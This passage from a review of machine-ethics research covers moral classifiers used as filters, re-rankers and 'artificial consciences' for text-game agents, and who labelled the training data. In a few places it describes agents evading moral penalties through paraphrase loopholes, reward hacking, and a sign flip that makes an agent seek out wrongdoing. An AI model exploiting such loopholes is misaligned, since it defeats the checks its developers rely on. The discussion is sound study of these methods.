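| Threshold | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings |
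|---|---|---|
| No filter | 71% | 29% |
| −0.5 | 44% | 13% |
| 0 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 6% |

This is a large reduction for a method that needed no examples of toxic text, but it isn't directly comparable with rival methods' results. The researchers let GPT-2 choose from more tokens than the testbed's usual settings allow, because the filter would shorten the list. Under the usual settings, unfiltered GPT-2 was worse, at 87% and 47%. PPLM, a rival method that alters GPT-2's activations as it generates text, reduced the 87% to 49%. The filter, at a threshold of 0, reduced 71% to 31%, which is still a larger relative reduction, but the advantage is smaller than comparing 49% with 31% suggests.

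Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 hardly reduced toxicity, but it changed what GPT-2 wrote about. Given the opening "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an", unfiltered GPT-2 wrote an insult. It wrote "employee or contractor" with a threshold of 0 and "angel in my life" with a threshold of 0.5. The last completion is more cheerful than the second, but not noticeably more polite.

The test also counts only failures to block toxic text, not harmless text blocked by mistake. The researchers expected a threshold of −0.5 to exclude subjects such as murder, and a threshold of 0 to exclude everything negative, including lies, but a court report has to mention both murder and lies. "Eating meat" scores −0.6 on BERT's direction, so even the loosest of the three thresholds might block a recipe for beef stew.

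### Delphi as a re-ranker

Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose between sentences instead of blocking them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write five-sentence stories about everyday life. As the model wrote, it produced several candidate continuations, and the system kept the ones Delphi rated most positively. Three annotators rated each of 100 stories on moral qualities such as care and fairness, and on whether the characters ended up better or worse off. The stories guided by Delphi scored between 12.1% and 30.5% higher on these measures than the best alternative, without any loss in language quality.

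One of the alternatives re-ranked the sentences with a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive the wording is. Delphi outperformed it, which is some evidence that Delphi's scores reflect more than pleasantness, although a test on a hundred very short stories cannot settle the question. There was serious doubt about whether BERT's line from "torture" to "cuddle" measured anything more than pleasantness.

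A re-ranker needs no threshold, which removes one arbitrary choice. But it can only pick from the candidates it gets, so if they are all cruel, it picks the least cruel one. It also influences the output when every candidate is acceptable. For example, a story generator that always takes the kindest continuation will have trouble writing a convincing villain.

### Jiminy Cricket

Agents raise a harder problem than text generators because they pursue a goal, and an immoral action may be the quickest way to reach it. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test for this from 25 text adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player types commands such as "open door", and the game describes what happens next.

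Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code to mark every morally significant event. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2, and trespassing or lying as 1. In a check on 42 scenarios, two annotators gave the same detailed label 95% of the time.

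The games award points with little regard for whether an action is moral. When human experts played for the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral. An agent trained only to earn points would learn to repeat such actions.

The researchers started from an existing agent called CALM. A version of GPT-2 generates possible commands, and a second network estimates Q(c, a), the future points expected from taking action a in situation c. The agent then samples a command with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it usually picks one with a high value.

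To this the researchers added what they call an artificial conscience. It is a language model fine-tuned on everyday scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. The system turns the command into a sentence, such as "I steal purse.", and the model returns an immorality score f(a). The agent then uses adjusted values:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ].

The term in square brackets is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10 and τ to 0.39. With invented values for three commands, the adjustment works like this:

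| Command | Q | f | Q′ | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal purse | 6 | 0.90 | −4 | 88% | 0.03% |
| Ask for help | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 12% | 95% |
| Wait | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.6% | 5% |

A penalty of 10 effectively bans a command, unless every available command exceeds the threshold. In that case, each command loses 10 and the probabilities do not change.

The researchers chose the threshold so that the conscience would wrongly flag 10% of harmless commands. They meant to use the students' annotations only for evaluation, but they also needed them to set the threshold, which gives the method a slight advantage it would not have in a new setting. Given one harmful and one harmless command from the games, the conscience rates the harmful one as more immoral only 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

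### How much harm the conscience prevented

To measure harm, the researchers added up the seriousness of everything bad that an agent did to others in one session.

| Agent | Harm per session | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| CALM with a perfect conscience | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

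Hendrycks and colleagues write that the conscience reduced harm by 64%, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is a reduction of 39%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13. They also say harm fell in 23 of the 25 games, but their per-game results show 22.

The effect also varied widely around the average. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the total reduction. In the other 23, harm fell by about a quarter. The agent made no progress in *Starcross* with or without the conscience, so that game shows that a conscience can prevent pointless damage, but not that it can do so while the agent makes progress.

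The same problem affects the claim that the conscience works "without sacrificing performance". CALM earned less than 4% of the available points, so it had little performance to sacrifice. The human experts' routes contained few unnecessary immoral actions but still caused far more harm than CALM did, which suggests that finishing these games requires some wrongdoing. A better player would probably have faced conflicts between points and morality that CALM never reached.

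The perfect conscience, which used the students' annotations in place of the classifier, almost eliminated harm while reducing performance by 0.2 percentage points. Changing the agent's choices therefore works well in these games, and most of the harm that remains with the classifier comes from its mistakes.

One cause of those mistakes is that the classifier receives only the command, so "I kill bear." gets the same score whether the bear is asleep or attacking a child. The annotations don't correct for this because they record whether an action is bad in some respect, even if other considerations could outweigh that. A human reader can treat such a label as one reason among several, but a penalty of 10 is too large for any ordinary number of points to outweigh.

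### Other ways to apply the conscience

Another version subtracts γ · f(a), so that the penalty grows with the immorality score without a threshold. It did worse on both measures, with a harm score of 2.42 and 3.1% of the points, probably because harmless commands rarely score exactly zero. A harmless command that scores 0.2 loses 2 points of value, which can easily change the agent's choice.

In another version, Hendrycks and colleagues left the action values alone and deducted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each action the classifier flagged. Harm was 2.15, between the figures for CALM with and without the conscience. Even with perfect labels, it fell only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 for the penalty on action values. An agent that learns from its rewards has to do something harmful before it learns to avoid it, and a deduction of 0.5 may not outweigh the points a harmful action earns.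 But a reward comes after the action, so it can depend on what happened, which, as they point out, sometimes matters for whether the action was wrong.

They also replaced the classifier with one trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which estimates how pleasant a situation is. Compared with the original classifier, total harm was higher, at 2.44, but harm of the most serious kind was about a quarter lower. A developer choosing between the two would therefore be deciding which wrongs matter more.

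Jiang and colleagues mention later work that used Delphi to guide agents in the same kind of game away from harmful actions, and other work that used it to make chatbots safer. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) describes a text-game agent called GALAD that applies moral knowledge earlier, when commands are generated. A large language model trained on common-sense morality, which the paper calls a value prior, is used to train a much smaller model to suggest less harmful commands. Unlike the conscience in Jiminy Cricket, the small model takes the situation into account, and the system doesn't have to run the large model on every command. However, the moral knowledge is now part of the command generator, so a developer who wants to change it has to retrain the generator.

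### Better players on MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which the player picks from a list of options instead of typing commands. Its annotations cover thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, deception and manipulation. Agents get much further in these games than in ones that require typed commands, so they provide a better test of how much acting morally reduces an agent's performance.

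Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, report that an agent with an artificial conscience did better than the same agent without one on ten of thirteen kinds of immoral behaviour, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest the conscience may have missed white lies and lies of omission because the ETHICS dataset does not clearly label these as wrong, though they had no access to the data needed to confirm this.

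Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games. In their results, deception and trespassing fell too, and they did not measure betrayal. They selected games in which many kinds of wrongdoing occur, which may explain the difference. They also tested their own method, which leaves the trained agent as it is and mixes its preferences with those of a separate classifier at the moment of choice:

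π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a).

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and α sets how much influence the classifier has. P_classifier is higher for actions that are less likely to involve one chosen kind of wrongdoing, such as killing.

| Agent | Share of available points | Violations (random choices = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
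| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
| Classifier mixed in, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |

The trained conscience performed well. It prevented about nine-tenths of the extra violations that came with pursuing points, while reducing the score by about 7%. Ten games is a small sample, but the agent had points to lose in these games and kept most of them.

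Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method had the fewest violations in total, but it also lost nearly half of the points at α = 0.5 and scored no better than random choices at α = 1. The formula suggests that this happens because a classifier for killing gives roughly equal probabilities to all the options in a scene where none of them involves killing. At α = 0.5, the agent then makes about half of its choices almost at random. A penalty like the one in Jiminy Cricket has no effect on such a scene.

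Mixing is also less effective than a penalty at preventing harmful actions that the agent strongly favors. If the agent assigns a 90% probability to killing someone and the classifier assigns it 5%, the mixture with α = 0.5 still assigns it 47.5%.

The method is more useful for reducing one kind of wrongdoing. With α = 1, killing fell from 162 to 50 on the same scale, which is half the level of the random agent. But reducing one kind can increase another. Across the steered agents, killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games. Most people would accept that trade-off, but a developer who tracked only killing would not know about it.

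Swoboda and Lauwaert use results of this kind to argue that an agent with an artificial conscience embodies moral values, because it contains a model that ranks its options morally and its behaviour changes accordingly. A cash machine, by contrast, shows customers their true balance but contains no representation of honesty. Their conclusion opposes the view, held by some philosophers, that technology is neutral and only its users have values. The argument works if embodying a value just means reliably ranking options by it. It doesn't establish whether the ranking is good, and a conscience trained on different labels would embody different values in the same sense.

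### Moral judgements in conversation

In the uses described so far, users don't see the score. In a conversation, the system tells them its judgement and they can ask about it, so it also needs to give reasons.

The Moral Integrity Corpus, which Ziems and colleagues published in 2022, contains 38,000 exchanges, each a question and a chatbot's reply, and 99,000 rules of thumb that annotators wrote about them. A rule of thumb states a moral conviction that would explain why somebody might find the reply acceptable or objectionable. If a chatbot said that it would read a partner's messages, for example, one annotator might write that people should respect their partner's privacy, and another that it is reasonable to look for evidence of cheating. The corpus can include both because it has more than two rules per exchange on average. A model trained on it can generate rules for new replies, and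 a developer can then check whether a reply breaks a rule they care about. This is more informative than a score, but someone still has to choose which rules count.

MoralDial, a framework by Sun and colleagues, trains chatbots on discussions with a simulated user who has a particular moral outlook. The chatbot expresses a view, explains it, revises it, and infers what follows for related cases. The idea is sensible, since people also learn a good deal of morality by arguing about it. But a chatbot should change its mind only when it hears a good objection. If the training examples mostly reward agreement with the simulated user, the chatbot may learn to give way to anyone who objects.

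*Alfie* (Turan and Rothkopf, 2020) describes a social robot that answers users' moral questions using sentence embeddings from models such as BERT. Users who disagree with an answer can offer another, and the robot can learn from it. Alfie is therefore one of the few systems of its kind that the people affected by its judgements could correct.

A system that learns moral judgements from user corrections needs a rule for how much each correction counts. If the latest correction always overrides earlier ones, the system's judgements depend on who corrected it last. If the system averages corrections, a minority can object repeatedly without ever changing an answer, while an organised group of pranksters might change one quickly. The developer has to choose between these risks, and so still influences the system's judgements even when users can correct them.

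People may also take a dialogue system's verdict as advice, which makes an error more serious than it would be in a re-ranker for short stories. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

### Arguments for a separate moral component

If the moral score comes from a separate component, a developer can examine that component on its own. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi with this in mind. It paraphrases a query and splits it into parts, then collects Delphi's verdict on each part along with verdicts from hand-written rules such as "do not kill". It marks contradictory pairs of verdicts and looks for the most consistent set. For "mass genocide for greater good", the final answer is negative, and a developer can see which rules and parts of the query led to it. Anyone who disagrees with a rule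 can change it without retraining Delphi. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme queries chosen to cause errors and fell by 2.0% on the ordinary Norm Bank. That seems a good trade-off, since mistakes on morally extreme queries are worse than mistakes on ordinary ones.

A separate component can also serve several systems. The filter based on BERT's moral direction can work with other generators if the developer can access their lists of probable next tokens, whereas PPLM needs a newly trained classifier for each generator. Delphi also adapted to two hate speech benchmarks. After training on 100 examples from each, it beat the best comparison model by 4.05% on one and 5.81% on the other.

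Reusing a moral model spreads its errors as well as its benefits. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that particular groups have particular human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of all the statements, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. A chatbot that used Delphi as a filter could inherit this bias even if its own model lacked it. But correcting Delphi once would improve every system that used it, and the researchers reduced the overall rate to 0.7% with extra training data.

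### Thresholds and loopholes

Developers make moral choices when they set the numbers in these systems. Setting the threshold at 0.39 in Jiminy Cricket means accepting that one harmless command in ten gets a penalty. A developer might lower it to prevent more harm or raise it to give the agent more freedom of action. Choosing α in MACHIAVELLI involves a similar trade-off, and Mujtaba and colleagues say that the right value may differ between applications. Users rarely see these numbers and would find it hard to infer them from an agent's behaviour.

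A separate component is also easy to turn against its purpose. In the method of Mujtaba and colleagues, changing one sign in the classifier's formula makes the agent seek out a kind of wrongdoing instead of avoiding it. When they did this to agents trained with the artificial conscience, deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of the agent trained only for points. The researchers present this as flexibility, since a developer might need to undo training that turned out to be mistaken. That use is legitimate, but anyone who controls the software can make the same change.

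A system can also find actions that score well without being good. Suppose the conscience rates "I steal purse." at 0.9 and "I take purse." at 0.2, and the game treats the two commands as the same action. The penalty removes the first command, the second keeps its high value, and the agent takes the purse. The agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it simply chooses the most valuable command that is not penalized.

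Training a system on a moral score makes it more likely to generate outputs that exploit loopholes in the score, which researchers call reward hacking. A filter or a penalty can only let such outputs through when the system happens to generate them. Mujtaba and colleagues mention reward hacking as a reason to adjust an agent's choices instead of its rewards, but they did not test how often it happens under either method.

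The best protection against loopholes in the moral scores in these studies was to measure success in some other way. If the researchers had evaluated the results with the same scores, exploiting a loophole would have looked like an improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues measured harm with the students' annotations, so an agent that evaded the moral score by using another name for the purse would still have been caught taking it. Human readers evaluated the stories guided by Delphi, and a separate toxicity tool evaluated the filtered text from GPT-2.

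### Training the main model instead

The study by Mujtaba and colleagues shows that some researchers were still building separate moral classifiers in late 2025, though one study cannot show how common this is. Swoboda and Lauwaert attribute most of the improvement in large language models' behaviour to two methods that train the main model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles.

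The first of these still uses a learned score as a training reward, much like the one in Jiminy Cricket, and the second model is usually no longer running by the time a user types a question. The main model can use the whole conversation, whereas Jiminy Cricket's classifier received only a few words, and it does not need a separate check on every sentence. But nobody can separate out the moral part to inspect or replace it, and the score usually reflects how helpful or well written people found an answer as well as whether they found it moral.

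A developer can also tell a capable model to behave well. In Pan and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others reduced every kind of wrongdoing by GPT-4 except deception, which increased slightly. GPT-4 behaved best when the instructions also told it not to care about the game's achievements. This approach takes by far the least effort, but it relies on how the model learned to interpret words such as "harm" during training.

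These approaches can work together. When Mujtaba and colleagues applied their classifiers to agents already trained with an artificial conscience, many kinds of violation became even less frequent, but the reduction was smaller than in agents trained only to score points.

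## Whose verdicts the labelled data contains

Nearly nine-tenths of the examples in the Norm Bank come from the work of 137 crowdworkers, whom Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) hired to write and annotate rules of thumb about everyday behaviour for *Social Chemistry 101*. Jiang and colleagues later turned this material into about 1.5 million training examples for Delphi, roughly 11,000 per worker.

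### From a Reddit post to a label

One of the situations in Social Chemistry comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Somebody wanted to withdraw a friend's invitation to their wedding. The post became a set of labels in four steps:

1. The researchers kept the title of the post and dropped the rest. They also ignored the votes in which other members of the forum had said who was in the wrong.
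2. A crowdworker read the title and wrote rules of thumb about it. One rule calls it tacky to withdraw a wedding invitation. Another allows people who pay for a celebration to invite whoever they want.
3. Another worker, usually a different one, split each rule into an action and a judgement, and placed the judgement on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The instructions told this worker to record the rule's judgement, even if they disagreed with it.
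4. Jiang and colleagues converted the result into Delphi's classes of good, discretionary and bad.

The label reflects only the moral verdict of the person who wrote the rule, and even that may not be the writer's own opinion. The guidelines asked for the basics of acceptable conduct, as one might explain them to a five-year-old. A worker who saw nothing wrong with withdrawing the invitation could still have written that it was rude, in which case the label records what one American crowdworker thought other people expected.

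Forbes and colleagues required each worker to pass a paid test with a quiz on the guidelines, then checked all of that worker's rules by hand until they were satisfied. This screening must have improved the quality of the writing, but it also let the researchers' idea of a good rule of thumb influence who stayed. Workers could skip any situation they marked as unclear, sexual, or "dark / disturbing / controversial", so the data may contain little about some of the subjects people disagree on most.

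### What is known about the annotators

The other three sources of the Norm Bank also relied on crowdworkers. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to them, so their table of annotator demographics only repeats what each dataset's creators had reported. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) collected the same kind of information in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, and the last column here draws on what they collected.

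| Source | Where the situations came from | How they got their labels | The annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the "Dear Abby" advice column | Workers wrote rules, and workers transcribed the judgements | 89% white, 66% under 40, 80% with at least some college education |
| Moral Stories | Workers' stories based on rules from Social Chemistry | Workers wrote one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it | 77% white, 56% under 40, 89% with some college education |
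| Social Bias Frames | Posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites | Workers marked posts as offensive or lewd | 82% white, average age 36 |
| ETHICS | Short crowdsourced scenarios | Workers on Mechanical Turk judged them | Nothing reported |

The workers for Social Chemistry were 55% women, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Seven per cent were Black, or about ten people, which is too few to represent the range of moral opinion among Black Americans.

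None of the four datasets came with information about the annotators' politics or religion. Fraser and colleagues cite a survey of American workers on Mechanical Turk, which found that the workers were younger and better educated than the general population, had lower incomes, and were more likely to be white, Democratic or liberal. The Norm Bank's annotators probably leaned the same way, but nobody measured it.

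Even less is known about the people who judged Delphi's answers in the accuracy test, because Jiang and colleagues did not collect their age, gender or other characteristics. If these workers shared the original annotators' outlook, they would have marked answers that reproduced a slant in the labels as correct.

### Did the workers' backgrounds affect their answers?

Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules of thumb and tested whether the workers' characteristics predicted their answers. Each regression coefficient in the table estimates how much an answer changes when one characteristic rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

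| Characteristic | How many people agree with this judgement of the action? | How much cultural pressure is there? | How good or bad is the action, according to the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.104 | – | – |
| Living in a more urban area | 0.085 | – | – |
| Larger household | 0.080 | – | – |
| Living in a state that votes Democratic | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| More education | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
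| Age, income or social class | – | – | – |

These effects are small, but the last column, which became Delphi's label, could not have shown much difference even if background matters. The workers were transcribing somebody else's judgement, and a conservative and a liberal can agree that "tacky" expresses disapproval. The first column records how popular workers thought a judgement was, so it shows that women and city-dwellers expected slightly more people to agree with the rules, not that they agreed more themselves.

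The question about cultural pressure is more informative, because it asks what the workers or people they know feel. Only politics made a significant difference to the answers, and the difference was small. However, the researchers measured politics by how a worker's state had voted, which counts a Republican in California as a Democrat and so makes any real difference look smaller. The results do not include race. Forbes and colleagues also write that women and younger workers chose more favourable judgements, but their results table shows a significant effect only for education.

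The 50 workers in this experiment all annotated rules that had already been written. But a worker's moral outlook can affect the label when they write the rule, so a better test would give people from different groups the same situation and compare the rules they write.

### Three meanings of "diverse"

Jiang and colleagues called their data diverse in the first version of the Delphi paper. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), a critical response to that paper, counts 16 uses of the word and distinguishes three things it could mean: that the examples cover many topics and kinds of wording, that the annotators come from many backgrounds, or that the moral views in the data differ.

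The Norm Bank covers diverse topics, from lifting weights to plagiarism in a computer science class, but the same 137 workers could have judged a million more situations and the data would still contain only their verdicts. Someone estimating the share of Americans who approve of an action would learn no more from one worker's 11,000 answers about other actions. Even if the 137 workers had been a random sample of Americans, which they were not, an estimate based on all of them would have had a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

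Combining datasets does not solve this problem either. The rules in Moral Stories come from Social Chemistry, so two of the four sources draw on the same moral rules. Talat and colleagues add that all the sources rely on Reddit to some degree, and that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population.

The first version of the Delphi paper described the annotations as collected "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". Recruiting this way produces whatever mix of people already uses the recruitment website. To get a varied group, researchers usually have to set quotas or seek out people from underrepresented groups.

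Even if the annotators matched the population in age, race, sex and income, the moral views in the data could still be narrow. Talat and colleagues call demographic characteristics an imperfect proxy for moral views, since two white graduates of the same age can disagree completely about euthanasia. People who do small paid tasks online may also share traits that the usual demographic categories don't cover.

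The instructions given to annotators can narrow the range of views further. A vegetarian who is asked what society expects will probably write that it is okay to eat meat, so adding a thousand vegetarians to the workforce might not change that label. To find out whether the views in a dataset are diverse, researchers would have to ask the annotators about their own moral attitudes. Talat and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this for Delphi. Even if a dataset contains varied views, a model trained on it may reflect only one of them if its developers keep just the majority's answer to each question.

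### Giving Delphi a moral questionnaire

Even if nobody asked the annotators about their values, researchers can still look for those values in the model. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. They expected its answers to resemble the views of young, English-speaking North Americans.

- The Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale measures how far people base morality on individual rights and freedoms (autonomy), on duties to a group (community) or on purity and religion (divinity).
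- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures the importance of each of the five moral foundations.
- The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures two beliefs: that everybody's welfare counts equally (impartial beneficence) and that harming some people can be right if it serves a greater good (instrumental harm).

People answer these questionnaires on scales with six or seven points, but Delphi's answers fall into only three classes. The researchers therefore replaced each item on the first scale with ten prompts. They gave one point for each answer expected of someone who valued the concern, and half a point for each neutral answer. This is how Delphi scored on an item about religious tradition, which belongs to divinity.

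| Prompt | Expected | Delphi | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action that is a religious tradition | Good | Neutral | 0.5 |
| It can never be wrong | Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| It may be wrong | Disagree | Disagree | 1 |
| It may be right | Agree | Agree | 1 |
| It can never be right | Disagree | Disagree | 1 |
| Five prompts on whether religious tradition is relevant to moral judgement | Relevant | Not relevant, each time | 0 |

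The total is 3.5 out of 10. Overall, autonomy scored highest, followed by divinity and then community. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest. Delphi fully agreed with impartial beneficence when the prompts described acting on it, and rejected every example of instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

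Fraser and colleagues compare this profile with psychologists' findings about people. Younger Americans rely mainly on autonomy. Older people endorse more of the moral foundations than younger people do, and highly educated people are less attached to loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals put care and fairness above the other foundations, while conservatives value all five about equally. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to accept impartial beneficence and less likely to accept instrumental harm. On each of these points Delphi is closer to the young, liberal and educated groups, and most of the annotators probably belonged to those groups.

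The match is suggestive, but it does not show that the annotators caused it, because the researchers tested only Delphi and not the model it was built from. Delphi needed very few examples from the Norm Bank to reach most of its accuracy, so much of its moral outlook may have come from the text the earlier model was trained on. Giving the same questionnaires to UNICORN or T5, after a little training on the answer format, would have helped separate the two influences.

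### The limits of the questionnaires

A person's questionnaire score is meaningful because people answer related items consistently. Someone who defers to scripture, for example, will usually respect religious tradition too. Delphi scored 10 out of 10 on an item about actions that accord with the scriptures but 3.5 on the one about religious tradition, so although both items belong to divinity, an average would describe either result poorly.

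The answers about religious tradition also contradict each other. Delphi rejected both the claim that such an action can never be wrong and the claim that it may be wrong, although one of them must be true. The second rejection earned it a point. On an item about betraying one's group, it agreed that betrayal should not influence moral judgement and also that betrayal is the most important factor in it. A middling score on these scales can therefore mean either that a concern has moderate importance or that the answers are inconsistent.

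In the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people say whether they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". Delphi agreed with all of them, so its answers could not be used to rank the foundations. Fraser and colleagues instead measured how consistently it rejected milder opposing statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history". The result depends partly on how Delphi handles the word "sometimes". A patriot might well accept the milder statement and get a lower score as a result.

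Some results may also come from the way the labels were made. Delphi classed torturing the innocent person as wrong but *not* torturing him as neutral, with the comment "It's expected". Fraser and colleagues connect this with the philosophical distinction between causing harm and allowing it. A simpler explanation is that the middle level of the Social Chemistry scale, "Expected / OK", covers both what people must do and what they merely may do. Delphi's neutral class probably inherited this ambiguity, so the answer could mean that refraining from torture is a duty.

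Delphi's verdicts on short stories provide an independent check on the profile, with mixed results. Consistent with the profile, Delphi rejected instrumental harm in nine of ten dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. But it answered "It's ok" to the best-known one, in which pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one man.

The profile did much worse on five stories that are disgusting but harmless, including one about a family who eat their dog after a car kills it. In a study by Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), people whose morality rested mainly on autonomy were unlikely to call such acts wrong. Delphi condemned all five. It also condemned 11 of 16 merely odd acts that a group of 330 people aged 18 to 40 had not considered immoral, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

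The annotators probably wouldn't have called the salad wrong if asked. Delphi had probably learned from many etiquette rules that strange behaviour tends to get a negative label, and applied this pattern too widely. So a model's verdict on an unusual case may not reflect the views of the annotators or anyone else.

Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires have limits. All three come from Western universities, and psychologists have questioned whether Moral Foundations Theory applies equally well everywhere. The questionnaires would not have shown what Delphi had learned about concerns they leave out, including any that are central to other moral traditions.

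### One annotator per language

Collecting data in more languages seems likely to widen the range of verdicts. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, about half of them hate speech. Native speakers labelled the moral concerns in each tweet, using the virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory, and highlighted the words that supported each label. Unlike ETHICS, *MFTCXplain* also records information about the annotators' backgrounds so that others can look for bias.

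Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators. The other three languages, which make up nearly two-thirds of the tweets, had one each. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of a culture from that of an individual annotator. For example, tweets labelled with the virtue of authority contain about 15% of the words in the Persian part of the collection but less than 1% of those in the Italian part. That gap could reflect a difference between the two annotators rather than between Iranians and Italians.

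The figures for the corresponding vice, subversion, suggest otherwise, at 12% of the words in Italian and 3% in Persian. Together, the virtue and the vice account for 18% in Persian and 13% in Italian, a much smaller gap. Perhaps the Persian tweets defend authority where the Italian ones attack it, or one annotator tended to choose the virtue and the other the vice. The tweets also came from different sources, and many of the Italian ones were about politics and immigration. A second annotator for each language would have shown how much of the difference came from the individual annotators.

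The two Portuguese annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 in every category (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But they had discussed their disagreements before the final scores, which Trager and colleagues report raised agreement. Discussion is a sensible way to correct misunderstandings, but scores taken afterwards don't measure how often two people would independently see the same moral concern.

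The same problem limits what the collection can show about language models. Trager and colleagues found that models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B predicted the moral labels poorly, and concluded that current models have a limited capacity to reflect human moral reasoning. For three of the four languages, though, the test measured agreement with one person, and no figure shows how well a second person would have predicted those labels.

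### Where moral intuitions are stable

A narrow group of annotators matters less if other groups would have given the same verdicts. Jiang and colleagues give this reply, citing a 2021 review by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery disputed Knobe's claim in 2023. Both sides can be partly right, because some kinds of case produce much more agreement than others.

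The argument that it matters little who labels the data is strongest for serious harm without any excuse. Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds common elements in the moral systems of very different societies, including work on prohibitions of homicide. An agent that only needs to avoid murder and theft in a text game could probably learn to do so from almost any group of annotators.

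People may also agree about which of two actions is worse while disagreeing about whether either is permissible. In a variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five workers is to push a large man off a bridge. Awad and colleagues put dilemmas of this kind to 70,000 people in 42 countries and found that people were less willing to push the man than to pull the switch. The researchers report both universals and variations between countries. Their results give some support to a score that ranks actions, but much less to any particular threshold for calling an action wrong.

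For harmless acts that offend people, the evidence goes against the reply. In the study that included the story about the dog, groups in the United States and Brazil gave different verdicts. The findings on age, education and politics also show that Americans disagree about how much loyalty, authority and purity matter. The survey of Americans for Value Kaleidoscope found no significant differences between groups, but it measured whether people agreed with particular considerations, not which they thought should prevail when considerations conflict.

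Etiquette varies most obviously between cultures. Delphi's answers reflect some of this variation. It classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. An American annotator would have little reason to write a rule about which hand to eat with.

Much of Social Chemistry covers matters like these, including wedding guests, household chores and whether to tip a cashier. The reply therefore works best for verdicts on murder and torture, which almost anyone could predict without a dataset, and worst for the everyday situations that make up most of the Norm Bank.

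## Whose morality the models' training text carries

A language model picks up patterns of moral opinion from ordinary text before anyone gives it any moral labels. In most cases, nobody knows who wrote that text. Schramowski and colleagues write that the norms in BERT come from an "(unknown) group of people". They suggest that BERT may mostly reflect English-speaking cultures of the 21st century, because its training text consisted mainly of English books and the English Wikipedia.

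### How moral opinion gets into text

Language models learn by predicting words. "Stealing" often appears near "arrested" or "ashamed" and rarely near "generous", so a model that captures this pattern makes better predictions. It can therefore learn that people disapprove of stealing even if no writer states it. What it learns depends on who wrote the text, which language they used, and what they considered worth writing about.

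The people who wrote the training text are far from a random sample of humanity. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half of the world's population, had no internet access as of 2023. It adds that people outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are less likely to be literate, and that AI companies can less easily collect what they write. The text is also mostly in English. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) reports that only about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in other languages. An Ethiopian who writes in Amharic will have had almost no influence on such a model, and one who writes in English for foreign readers may not be typical of Ethiopians.

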